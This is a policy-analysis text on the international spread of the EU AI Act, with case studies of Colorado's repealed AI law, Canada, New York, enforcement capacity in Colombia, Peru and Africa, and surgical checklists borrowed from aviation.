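A country that now requires labels on AI-generated content could have taken the idea from either the EU or China. China began requiring labels on some AI-generated content in January 2023, before the EU adopted its own rule, and its more detailed labelling measures took effect in September 2025. Only the drafting history, or some unusual detail in the wording, would show which source a country used.

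### Countries that chose otherwise

Japan, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Singapore considered how to regulate AI while the EU was writing its law or soon afterwards, and none adopted a general law on the same model.

Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it carries no penalties and promotes AI research and use through guidance and cooperation. It aims to encourage innovation and stay in line with international norms.

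The United Kingdom said in a 2023 white paper that it preferred to regulate the outcomes AI is likely to produce in a particular application, and would not give risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. It left the task of regulating to existing regulators.

Switzerland decided in February 2025 to keep legal changes as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It planned to draft a bill by the end of 2026 to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention. According to CEPA, Swiss authorities want to stay compatible with the EU so that Swiss companies don't suffer.

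Singapore argued in its 2023 strategy that different uses of AI need different limits on risk. For example, it said that AI that improves a video game is very different from AI that helps a manager choose job candidates.

The AI Act lists hiring as high-risk and leaves most video games alone. Singapore's example draws the same line, so it is a weak argument against the Act. Park's better objection is that the EU gives much the same duties to every high-risk use, although a hiring tool mainly needs to be fair and a power grid mainly needs to be safe. A person should probably approve each hiring decision, while a power grid operator may only need to watch the system and be able to stop it.

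The Act's high-risk duties had not begun, so none of the four governments could have rejected it because of its results. Closeness to the EU doesn't reliably predict whether a country will adopt the Act either. CEPA contrasts Switzerland with Norway, which is bringing the Act into its own law. But Norway adopts much of the EU's single-market law as a member of the European Economic Area, so its decision is weaker evidence of the Act's appeal than a free choice would be.

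### The same words from a common ancestor

Two laws can resemble each other because their drafters copied from the same third text. For AI laws, the most likely common source is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that defined an "AI system" in 2019 and revised the definition in 2023. Almada points out that the AI Act adopted the OECD's definition.

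| Text | Outputs it lists | What the outputs affect | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual environments | A given set, defined by humans |
| OECD, 2023 | The same, plus content | Physical or virtual environments | Explicit or implicit |
| EU AI Act | The same, plus content | Physical or virtual environments | Explicit or implicit |
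| South Korea | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real and virtual environments | Given |

The Korean definition is closer to the OECD's old wording than to the EU's. It omits "content", which is odd in a law with special rules for generative AI. A translator may have chosen "real" over "physical", but "content" is missing from more than one translation. The definition also has newer elements, such as a system that "infers" its results, which could have come from the revised OECD text or from the EU. The most likely explanation is that Korean drafters, who had been producing bills since 2021, updated an early version without replacing it.

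Counting this definition as a copy of the AI Act would overstate the EU's influence. Countries also had alternatives to the OECD wording. Japan's law, as rendered in Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025), defines AI as technologies that substitute for human cognition, reasoning and judgment. South Korea has a similar definition for "artificial intelligence" alongside its OECD-like one for "AI system".

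Shared mistakes and peculiar details are better evidence of copying than shared definitions. Vietnam uses the EU's term "conformity assessment" and attaches much the same list of duties to it. This is strong evidence, because a drafter would be unlikely to choose that combination independently. A general duty to manage risk is weak evidence, because companies and standards bodies had recommended risk management for years.

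Proof that one country copied another's rule is not evidence that the rule works. On paper, South Korea and the EU both require human oversight of AI that evaluates job applicants, but neither rule has yet been applied widely enough to show whether it protects them. In South Korea, the ministry exempts most such systems and is generally not issuing fines. In the EU, the requirement does not take effect until December 2027.

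### Few copies, several channels or mutual learning

CEPA concludes that the AI Act has inspired few imitators. It names Peru as the exception and says Canada and Brazil had similar bills. That count is now out of date, because Canada's bill has lapsed and Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed laws. CEPA is still right about the larger economies outside Europe. Only South Korea has a comparable national law in force, and its law is much lighter. In the United States, Colorado also borrowed from the EU, but the federal government did not.

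Almada expected the Act to be influential, though less so than the GDPR. Besides the pull of the European market, he describes several ways it could spread, including treaty negotiations, training for foreign regulators and help in building institutions. He distinguishes two obstacles. *Friction* comes from existing conditions, such as a lack of people who can apply the rules. *Resistance* is deliberate, as when companies lobby against a bill or a government wants a local solution. Training may reduce friction, but it will not persuade a government that objects to the rules themselves. South Korea faced mostly resistance, from industry and from within its own government.

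Crum doubts that the spread of AI rules is best understood as exporting them. He argues that governments face a common problem without knowing which rules work, so they try different approaches, watch one another and copy selectively. He calls this *experimentalist governance*, a term from the political theorists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. He considers the AI Act itself unsettled because it leaves most standards for later and has separate systems for supervising high-risk applications and general-purpose models.

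Countries have clearly copied the EU AI Act selectively. South Korea combined European duties with a Canadian term and part of a Californian bill, and Vietnam added a category of its own. There is much less evidence that the EU and these countries are learning from each other. South Korea's ministry has promised to revise its guideline on impact assessments once the EU publishes a template, but the EU attributed its own 2026 changes to delays in standards and preparations, not to lessons from South Korea. Governments have also had little to learn from, because they have mostly copied one another's drafts before anyone had results.

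Almada's account therefore fits the present evidence best. Crum's could become the better fit if the EU starts changing its rules in response to what happens elsewhere. South Korea's grace period could end as early as January 2027, almost a year before the EU's high-risk duties begin, so European officials may be able to study South Korea's enforcement record before they have their own.

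## Case reports from North America: Colorado, Canada and New York

In May 2024, Colorado enacted a broad AI law with recognisably European features. It repealed the law two years later, before any company had to comply. There is therefore no evidence of compliance, enforcement or reduced harm, but the legislature's reversal is documented in detail.

### From signing to repeal

Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205 on the last day of its session, four weeks after Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced it. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 but told lawmakers he did so "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, and a companion bill set up a group to suggest changes before then.

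Legislators tried twice in 2025 to revise the law. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, describes several competing bills that failed before legislators agreed at the last minute to delay the law's start to 30 June 2026. Polis formed a working group in October 2025, which published a proposal on 17 March 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official who could enforce the law, agreed to a pause. Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

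The pause on enforcement also covers the replacement law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from even investigating a violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI can make that request up to 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. Colorado's new law may therefore take effect before anyone can enforce it.

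### How European the 2024 law was

The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), describes the 2024 law as modelled on the EU's risk-based framework. The drafting history suggests that a Connecticut bill was the more immediate model. According to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2024), lawmakers from nearly thirty states met seven times in a group led by Connecticut Senator James Maroney. Maroney and Colorado's Rodriguez then coordinated their bills, and the Colorado bill largely tracked Connecticut's. IAPP's *Colorado awaits fate of AI regulation bill* reports that Rodriguez described this work at a hearing to assure colleagues that Colorado wasn't acting alone.

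The wording of Colorado's law is better evidence of a European source. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) exempted systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" and systems that detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing a human assessment. Article 6 of the EU AI Act has both exemptions in almost the same words. Colorado also required risk management to be an "iterative process" over a system's life cycle, with "regular, systematic review", and Article 9 has nearly the same phrase. The European text probably reached Colorado by way of Connecticut.

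Colorado adapted the rules it borrowed. The law's main duties concerned only "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact between protected groups. Developers and deployers owed consumers "reasonable care", an idea from American negligence law, and the law presumed they had taken it if they followed the listed steps. The law contained no bans and required no conformity assessment.

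Colorado also moved one of the heaviest duties in the EU rules, running the risk management process, from the provider to the deployer, such as an employer, landlord or clinic. The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the system.

### What was removed and what survived

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | Automated technology that "materially influences" one |
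| Decisions covered | Education, jobs, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same, without legal services; housing means buying or leasing a home |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None; existing discrimination laws apply |
| Internal controls | Risk management programme and impact assessments | None |
| Developer's information for deployers | Detailed documentation | Shorter documentation |
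| Notice and explanation | Statement before the decision, reasons after an adverse one | Brief notice before, explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Correction and human review | Both, after an adverse decision | Both, after an adverse decision |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years | Evidence of compliance, for three years |
| Reports of discrimination to the state | Within 90 days | None |
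| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Colorado's legislators kept the roles of developer and deployer, the rights of the person affected and most of the listed decisions, but removed the duties that governed how a company manages itself. Goodwin compares the result to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a federal law that makes lenders tell people when a credit report has counted against them. In effect, Colorado replaced a rule from another country with one that American lenders already followed in a different sector.

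The 2026 law is broader than the 2024 law in some respects. It drops exemptions for banks and credit unions, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that it applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. Goodwin also thinks "materially influences" is an easier test to meet than "substantial factor", but this is doubtful because the 2024 definition already covered any AI output that assisted a decision and could alter it.

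The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, thinks Coloradans lost protections they needed. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general among the losses, and notes that individuals still can't sue under the law. EPIC's case is strongest for bias that only shows up across many decisions. A rejected job applicant can now get an explanation and correct a mistake in her file, but she can't see whether the tool rejects older applicants more often than younger ones, which an impact assessment would have required the employer to check.

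Goodwin expects many companies to keep testing anyway. The 2026 law divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault and voids contracts that shift it from one to the other, so each has a reason to keep proof that it took care. But this incentive depends on people bringing claims under other laws, which they will rarely do unless they already suspect discrimination.

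Neither side is satisfied with the attorney general's draft rules. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. A lawyer for EPIC testified in October 2026 that many of the rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

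### Four explanations for the repeal

One explanation is that the borrowed rule clashed with American law on discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the 2024 law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in impact between groups and by exempting systems designed to increase diversity. xAI also claimed that the law was vague and restricted free speech. No court ruled on these claims before the repeal.

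The Justice Department attacked two provisions, both American in origin. One imposed liability for unintentional discrimination, which the Supreme Court had recognised in employment in 1971. The other exempted diversity programmes, an exemption the EU's AI Act does not contain. The constitutional dispute was therefore mostly about what Colorado had added to the European model. The dispute may explain why the 2026 law never mentions algorithmic discrimination, but not why legislators also dropped risk programmes in general.

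A more faithful copy might have met other constitutional objections. Gmeiner's (2026) Vienna master's thesis, *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, argues that key AI Act duties would face serious free speech problems if Congress enacted them, because American courts give governments much less room to weigh speech against other rights. The little case law so far gives this argument mixed support at most. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a federal court refused xAI's request to block a California law on disclosing training data, and xAI appealed.

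The cost of compliance better fits the pattern of what legislators removed. Polis warned in 2024 of a "complex compliance regime", according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, and legislators later cut the duties that would have taken the most staff time. The burden on small deployers explains less, because the 2024 law exempted some small businesses from risk programmes and impact assessments, whereas the 2026 law has no exemption based on size. Nobody had to comply with the 2024 law, so all estimates of its cost are forecasts.

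Before Polis signed the law, the Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups urged him to reject it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that he and the technology industry sought changes from the moment he signed it. This pressure explains why revision stayed on the agenda, but in 2025 it won industry only a delay. In 2026, the working group produced a text that, according to the governor's office, consumer advocates also broadly supported. Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original law, sponsored the replacement too, and told CBS News that the earlier law had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

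In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that criticised Colorado's law, threatened to restrict federal funding and created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, as KUNC reported in *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), attributes the effort to replace the law partly to the Trump administration. But Polis had formed the working group two months before the order, and the group published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued.

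Shook, Hardy & Bacon say the legislature adopted that proposal almost verbatim, while Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) describes only "some resemblance" between it and the bill. If Shook, Hardy & Bacon are right, the lawsuit had little influence on the content of the 2026 law. It could still have helped end the stalemate, since legislators who had failed twice now faced a federal lawsuit and a June deadline.

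It is also hard to tell whether Polis was responding to federal pressure or acting on his own views, because he had already supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The pressure continued after the repeal, when the FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement that treats Colorado's law as overridden where it conflicts with federal regulation.

Industry opposition and a sympathetic governor best explain why Colorado kept trying to change the law, and cost best explains which duties it removed. The lawsuit and the approaching deadline probably explain the timing. As with Britain's Industrial Relations Act, a home-grown law with the same duties might have met the same opposition.

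### What the EU's delay means for hosts

Some of Colorado's difficulty with its AI duties must come from the duties themselves, not just from importing them from Europe, because the EU had trouble with the same kind. It postponed those for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, 17 months after Colorado's were due to begin.

The EU and Colorado had different problems, however. The EU blamed delays in standards and national preparations, and it kept the duties. Colorado didn't have to wait for Europe's standards bodies, because its law referred to existing frameworks, including one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Colorado's legislators postponed the duties and then abolished them.

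The dates don't support Goodwin's claim that the EU's delay was among the concerns that prompted Colorado to set up the group behind the new law. Polis formed the group in October 2025, the European Commission proposed the delay that November, and EU negotiators agreed on it in May 2026. At most, the delay gave supporters of repeal another argument late in the process.

A host jurisdiction that doesn't want to go first could make its duties begin when usable standards appear, rather than on a fixed date. But people affected by AI decisions would have fewer protections until then, and the EU could move its dates again.

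### Canada's unfinished bill

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The bill would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, a term that South Korea later borrowed. The bill left the government to define these systems by regulation, so Parliament had to consider it without knowing which systems it would cover. In late 2023, the government proposed a list of high-impact uses and new duties for general-purpose models, which brought the bill closer to the European approach.

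A committee of the House of Commons was still studying the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and the parliamentary session ended. Every unfinished government bill lapsed. The timing was unrelated to the bill, but the bill had by then been in Parliament for two and a half years. Opponents could attack both its vague scope and its inclusion in a larger privacy bill.

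Colorado's legislators voted to remove the European-style duties, whereas Canada's never held a final vote on theirs, so the two cases differ even though both might be counted as failed transplants. Vague scope does not always stop a bill, since Vietnam's law passed quickly even though its scope was undefined.

### Why New York's borrowing went more easily

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). It covers models above a threshold of computing power. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

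Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rework it along the lines of California's SB 53. The revised version drops the original bill's ban on releasing certain models. New York kept some different rules, including a general deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works in practice.

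New York and California share a federal constitution, a common-law tradition and many of the same companies, which made the text easy to reuse. But Colorado's draft also came from a similar state, so similarity isn't enough for a transplant to succeed. New York also borrowed a law that was much easier to accept. SB 53 applies to a small number of large developers, several of which had published safety frameworks before any law required them. Since they already had to comply with California's law, a similar one in New York would add little cost. Colorado's 2024 law, by contrast, would have put new duties on employers, lenders and clinics across the state.

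New York also made it easier to borrow California's text by dropping its own strictest rule. California had done much the same, passing SB 53 after the governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047. New York was therefore copying a text that had already passed despite industry opposition.

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its privacy law, start on the same day as Colorado's 2026 law. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) finds that the two work similarly, although California's rules apply only when technology substantially replaces human decision-making.

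New York signed its law about a week after Trump's order, which shows that federal pressure alone doesn't always stop a state from regulating AI. A few cases can disprove a general claim, but they can't show how often transplants fail. They can't isolate a cause either, because New York and Colorado differed in the duties they imposed, the number of companies affected and what their governors wanted. People also chose to write about these laws because something dramatic happened to them, and borrowed rules that work without incident get less attention.

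Connecticut is a closer match for Colorado, because the two states considered nearly the same draft in 2024. Governor Ned Lamont's veto threat stopped it in Connecticut, while Polis signed Colorado's version despite his doubts. Connecticut then enacted a different AI law in 2026, which Mills describes as covering employment decisions, companion chatbots, advanced models and synthetic content. Neither state now requires the 2024 draft's broad programme of risk management and impact assessments.

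## Field reports on whether host countries can enforce

Colorado's legislators repealed the state's European-style AI duties before anyone could enforce them. Critics of similar laws in Latin America and Africa instead expect the laws to stay in force but the regulators to lack the staff, money or legal power to apply them. The evidence comes mainly from local lawyers, academics and journalists, who know what their regulators lack. But much of what they write about AI enforcement is prediction, because several of the laws are still drafts and the others are very new.

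### From complaint to fine

Suppose Colombia has adopted the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. An employer in Bogotá ranks job applicants with a tool that a foreign vendor built on another company's general-purpose model. The tool unfairly rejects older applicants.

The regulator first has to find the system. Rejected applicants often don't know that software ranked them, so the regulator needs a public register, incident reports or inspectors who visit employers. A small regulator that relies on complaints will miss most cases.

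The regulator then has to *obtain documents* about how the vendor trained and tested the tool. The employer can hand over its contract and the manual, but the vendor has the test records and the model's developer has the training data. If neither the vendor nor the developer has an office in Colombia, both can ignore the regulator's request. Even the European Commission reportedly had to press OpenAI and Anthropic for more complete documents.

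The regulator can run a basic test of the tool without those documents by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age and comparing the scores. It needs access through the employer's account, realistic applications in Spanish and someone who can analyse the results. A university could run the test for a regulator that has no laboratory. The test can reveal unfair rejections but usually not their cause.

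The regulator needs a clear legal power to order a change, and courts that will uphold that power. It can tell the employer to stop using the tool, but only the vendor can fix the tool, and the vendor may prefer to lose a Colombian customer than to make the fix.

The last step is to collect a fine. The regulator can pursue the employer in local courts, but a foreign company with no assets in the country may never pay unless it wants to keep selling there or a foreign authority helps.

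More money would help a small regulator find and test systems, but it would help much less with foreign companies that withhold documents or refuse to pay, because the regulator's influence over them depends mostly on the size of its market. A small country can therefore probably enforce rules on how employers, banks and clinics use AI much better than rules on how foreign companies build it.

### Colombia's second-hand duties

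Colombia has no general AI law, and its Congress has let two attempts lapse. The more recent, Bill 043 of 2025, expired without a vote on 19 June 2026, although President Gustavo Petro had asked Congress to treat it as urgent, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular* (2026). Petro's party then introduced Bill 025 of 2026. A lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) says the new bill largely repeats the old text, and another expects the new government not to support it as it stands. Lozano's *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* (2026) reported that the bill was still pending in early October, alongside a separate Senate bill.

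Colombia's Bill 025 would require risk and impact assessments, transparency, human oversight and monitoring for AI systems that could significantly affect people's rights. Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, argues that a Colombian company can't document a model it doesn't control. It may have no access to the model's training data, architecture, evaluations or internal safeguards. A Colombian law that ignored the EU's division of duties between provider and deployer could place the heaviest duties on the companies least able to meet them, while barely affecting foreign developers.

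How serious this is depends on how the final law divides the duties. The 2025 bill used one term, *responsable de IA* (the party responsible for AI), for everyone it regulated. Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, objected that this implied everyone was responsible for everything. South Korea had a similar problem when it merged the EU's roles. Gutiérrez's proposals appear in Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor's *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026), a submission to Congress from a discussion group of officials, companies, campaigners and academics. One would let the developer or provider do the impact assessment if it and the deployer agreed. The work would then go to the party that knows the system, but a small Colombian company may struggle to get a large American developer to agree.

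A deployer can still do part of the work. An employer doesn't need the training data to count how many older applicants its hiring tool rejects, or to check whether recruiters read the applications. Arias Rivera's argument is strong against requiring deployers to document foreign models, but much weaker against requiring them to assess their own use of AI.

Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, argues more broadly that the AI Act suits countries that develop the most advanced AI, not countries that only use it. But most EU member states also rely largely on models from elsewhere. The uses the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, can harm people wherever a company uses the system, and Ferrer agrees that the use of AI is already doing harm in the Philippines. The deployer's duties may be the most useful part of the Act to copy for countries that only use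 AI.

### Who would enforce the Colombian bill

The discussion group has held twelve sessions with more than 500 participants. Several of its working groups agreed that the science ministry should not be Colombia's AI authority, because it would have to both promote and police AI. They also thought the ministry lacked AI specialists, testing laboratories, a dedicated budget and operational independence. Some proposed a new agency with its own money and technical staff, and cited Colombia's energy and gas regulator as a model.

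Arias Rivera reports that Bill 025 still gives the role to the ministry. The ministry could update the list of high-risk uses after public consultation and issue binding recommendations on a system's level of risk. Other authorities would keep the power to intervene, so a case would have to pass from one agency to another when someone needed to order a change.

The Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor submission includes one participant's list of gaps in the 2025 bill, covering most steps of enforcement. The bill required no public register of high-risk systems and had no mechanism for reporting incidents, so the authority would have struggled to find systems. It set no duties for general-purpose models and gave accredited outside bodies no role in assessing systems. It also capped fines at 3,000 times the monthly minimum wage, which the participant thought might not deter large companies, while the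 EU's highest fines rise with a company's turnover. If Bill 025 repeats most of the old text, it may have the same gaps.

Colombia's technology industry raised a different objection to the 2025 bill, asking Congress to shelve it because 91.8 percent of the country's companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4 percent of those use AI, according to Lozano. Such low use of AI weakens the objection, since very few of these companies would have had to comply at first. The industry could still argue that the duties would discourage the rest from starting to use AI.

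### Peru's rules on existing budgets

Peru's Congress passed an AI law, Law 31814, in 2023, and the government set out the detailed rules in Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025). Those rules took effect on 22 January 2026, with deadlines spread over one to four years, according to the law firm Osterling's client alert *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

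*IA en el Perú* (2025), by the digital rights group Hiperderecho, explains that Peru's decree sorts uses of AI into prohibited, high-risk and acceptable. Developers of high-risk systems must keep records, arrange human oversight and adopt policies on security, privacy and transparency. DLA Piper's *Regulation governing the use of artificial intelligence in Peru* notes that AI used to recruit, evaluate or dismiss workers counts as high-risk, much as in the EU.

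The first compulsory deadline, 10 September 2026, covered health, education, justice, security, and economy and finance, according to Montezuma's *Tablero digital 2026* (2026). The supervisor is the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, according to CELE's *Informe legislativo 18*. It makes sense to begin with these fields because mistakes in them can do great harm, but the Secretariat therefore has to start with some of its hardest cases. Agencies must pay for the new work out of their existing budgets, the state news agency Andina reported in *Peru* (2025). Unless those budgets grow, officials who inspect AI systems will have to give up other work.

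The power to punish companies may also be unsettled. Aynosa (2026), in *IA y regulación en Perú*, warns companies of fines and suspended AI operations, including an immediate stop where there is a risk of irreversible harm. Yet a bill published by Peru's Congreso de la República would add an article stating that authorities can inspect and punish breaches under each sector's rules, which suggests its sponsors thought the existing powers were unclear.

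CEPA reports that analysts doubt Peru has enough oversight to make its AI laws effective. The first deadline passed less than three months ago, so a low number of inspections or fines would prove little yet. The secretariat's hiring and inspection plans would be better early evidence.

### Draft laws in Africa

Bills in Kenya and Ethiopia follow the EU's risk-based approach. Morocco was still considering legislation in June 2026. These descriptions come from allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), an analysis by the technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, who are critical of the trend.

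Yilma and Mutung'u argue that African countries should hesitate to add new digital laws while existing ones go largely unenforced. Their example is data protection, where many countries have no authority or an underfunded one. They also think legislators copy European rules without asking what AI is doing in their own countries. Automated content moderation, for example, works poorly in African languages. A government that copied the EU's list of high-risk uses would miss this problem, because content moderation isn't on the list.

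These objections call for different remedies. Even a law written entirely in Nairobi will go unenforced if nobody funds the authority, and a well-funded authority that applies the EU's list will still overlook content moderation. Yilma and Mutung'u raise the possibility that careless copying is why data protection is poorly enforced, which would be a case of the transplant effect.

They say Africa needs AI legislation, but they want governments to find out first how companies and public agencies use AI, who controls the data and who bears the harm. Such a survey would also help a regulator with the first step of enforcement, which is finding where the systems are.

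### Whether EU-style rules hold back poorer countries

The broadest attack on copying EU digital rules is *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter technology regulation. The author, Bhatti, calls the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism". She argues that the rules use up scarce public money, divert small companies from developing products, and favour Western firms that already know how to comply.

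Her evidence on costs is weaker than her conclusion. She attributes a 9.1 percent fall in South African output between 2013 and 2018 to restrictions on data flows, but the GDPR took effect only in May 2018, so laws copied from it can't have caused most of that fall. Other figures, such as an 8.1 percent drop in profits, come from companies in Europe. An example from Brazil is more relevant. The number of Western firms selling privacy technology there rose from zero to 17 in 2021, compared with four Brazilian ones. This suggests that foreign firms won much of the new compliance business, but not that Brazilian companies in general lost out.

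Bhatti also argues that regulators can't enforce many of these laws, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the laws do great economic damage. Both could be true if careful companies pay to comply while their competitors ignore the law. Better enforcement would then remove part of the unfairness but raise total compliance costs.

### How much capacity regulators have

Bhatti's figures on data protection regulators are more useful for AI law than her figures on costs. The table compares those regulators with the EU's AI Office.

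| Regulator | Reported capacity |
|---|---|
| Kenya, data protection | A 76 percent gap between its resources and its needs under the 2022–2025 plan |
| India, data protection | About 600 million entities to oversee, with no state-level offices |
| Egypt, data protection | Law passed in 2020, but still no authority in 2022 |
| Cape Verde, data protection | More than 1,300 approvals of international data transfers in 2022, and no fines |
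| EU AI Office | 140 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began, 40 of them working on AI safety |

Cape Verde's regulator was evidently busy with paperwork. The GDPR lets companies make many transfers of personal data abroad under standard contract terms without individual approval, so a closer copy of the current European rule might have freed staff to investigate complaints. A host country with few officials has good reason to identify duties that create work for the regulator but reveal little about risk.

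Richer countries have capacity problems too. The AI Act gave EU member states until August 2025 to name their authorities, and the EU later cited late national preparations when it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The EU's problems are probably easier to fix than Peru's, because its member states have functioning courts and product safety authorities. The Commission can also take a government to court for failing to appoint a regulator, whereas nobody outside Peru can make its government fund the secretariat.

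The Act also requires member states to report every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff. Copying this duty would cost a host country very little, and legislators would learn early if the regulator was short of either.

### Replies to the critics

One argument for legislating early is that a law builds enforcement capacity, because governments seldom hire inspectors for rules that don't exist. Kenya offers some evidence for this. It passed its data protection law in 2019, and its regulator has become active despite reporting that it had only about a quarter of the resources it needed. But Egypt still had no authority two years after passing its law. Kenya's AI bill would create an AI Commissioner, who would need engineers as well as lawyers.

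Countries could also pool their capacity in a regional body, and even Bhatti recommends regional cooperation on AI rules. This would help most with foreign companies, since a developer that can ignore one small country may not want to lose access to a whole region. The best working example is the EU's AI Office, but the EU already had common courts and a single market. An African Union convention on data protection gave African countries an alternative to the GDPR, but Kenya still borrowed heavily from the GDPR. There is little evidence so far that poorer countries can enforce AI rules together.

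The most urgent objection to waiting for better institutions is that people have no protection in the meantime. Revista Raya describes a Facebook page that had posted 1,146 videos of AI-generated people since September 2025 and gathered 384.5 million views. Fifty of the videos mentioned Colombia's new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, and all fifty favoured his government. They featured invented reporters and witnesses.

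It isn't clear that the lapsed bill would have prevented this harm. Facebook had already labelled the videos as AI content, and some viewers believed them anyway. The journalist who investigated the page couldn't find out who ran it, and a new authority might not have been able to either.

Governments that postpone an AI law can still enforce existing laws, as Nigeria's consumer protection agency did when it fined Meta. Labour, consumer and health inspectors could also investigate many harmful uses of AI, but usually only after someone has suffered, because the laws they enforce rarely require companies to test AI systems before using them.

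## Trials of safety practices moved from aviation to medicine

Nobody has measured whether a borrowed AI law reduces harm. The best measurements of safety practices borrowed from another sector come from hospitals, which took checklists and incident reporting from aviation. Hospitals count deaths and infections, and thousands of them adopted the same practices within a few years, so researchers could compare results before and after. None of this research concerns AI, and much of it tests voluntary practices rather than legal duties, but it can show whether people follow a borrowed procedure and whether following it makes anyone safer.

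American pilots began using checklists in the 1930s, after a test crew forgot to release a lock on a new Boeing bomber's controls and crashed. The editorial *Checklists as a central part of surgical safety culture* (2022) also points to a series of air accidents in the 1970s. Airlines learned from such accidents that junior crew members often noticed a danger but didn't challenge the captain, so they began training crews to speak up. Surgical teams have both problems, because an operation has many steps that are easy to forget and a nurse who sees a mistake may hesitate to correct the surgeon.

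### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. The team goes through it aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, team members introduce themselves by name and role, the surgeon describes the difficult steps, and the team checks that the patient has had antibiotics. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no sponge or needle is missing.

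*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, four in rich countries and four in poorer ones. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share with a major complication fell from 11 to 7 percent.

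Before introducing the checklist, a local leader at each of these hospitals received data on where the hospital's practice fell short. The hospitals translated the checklist where necessary, fitted it into their usual way of working and trained their staff. The study's organisers visited every site.

At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Giving antibiotics on time was an item on the checklist, so the checklist could plausibly have prevented infections. The results from one hospital in a richer country are harder to explain. Its staff already carried out all six measured safety steps for 94 percent of patients. That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7 percent. The new team briefings could be the reason, but nobody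 measured how well staff carried them out. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

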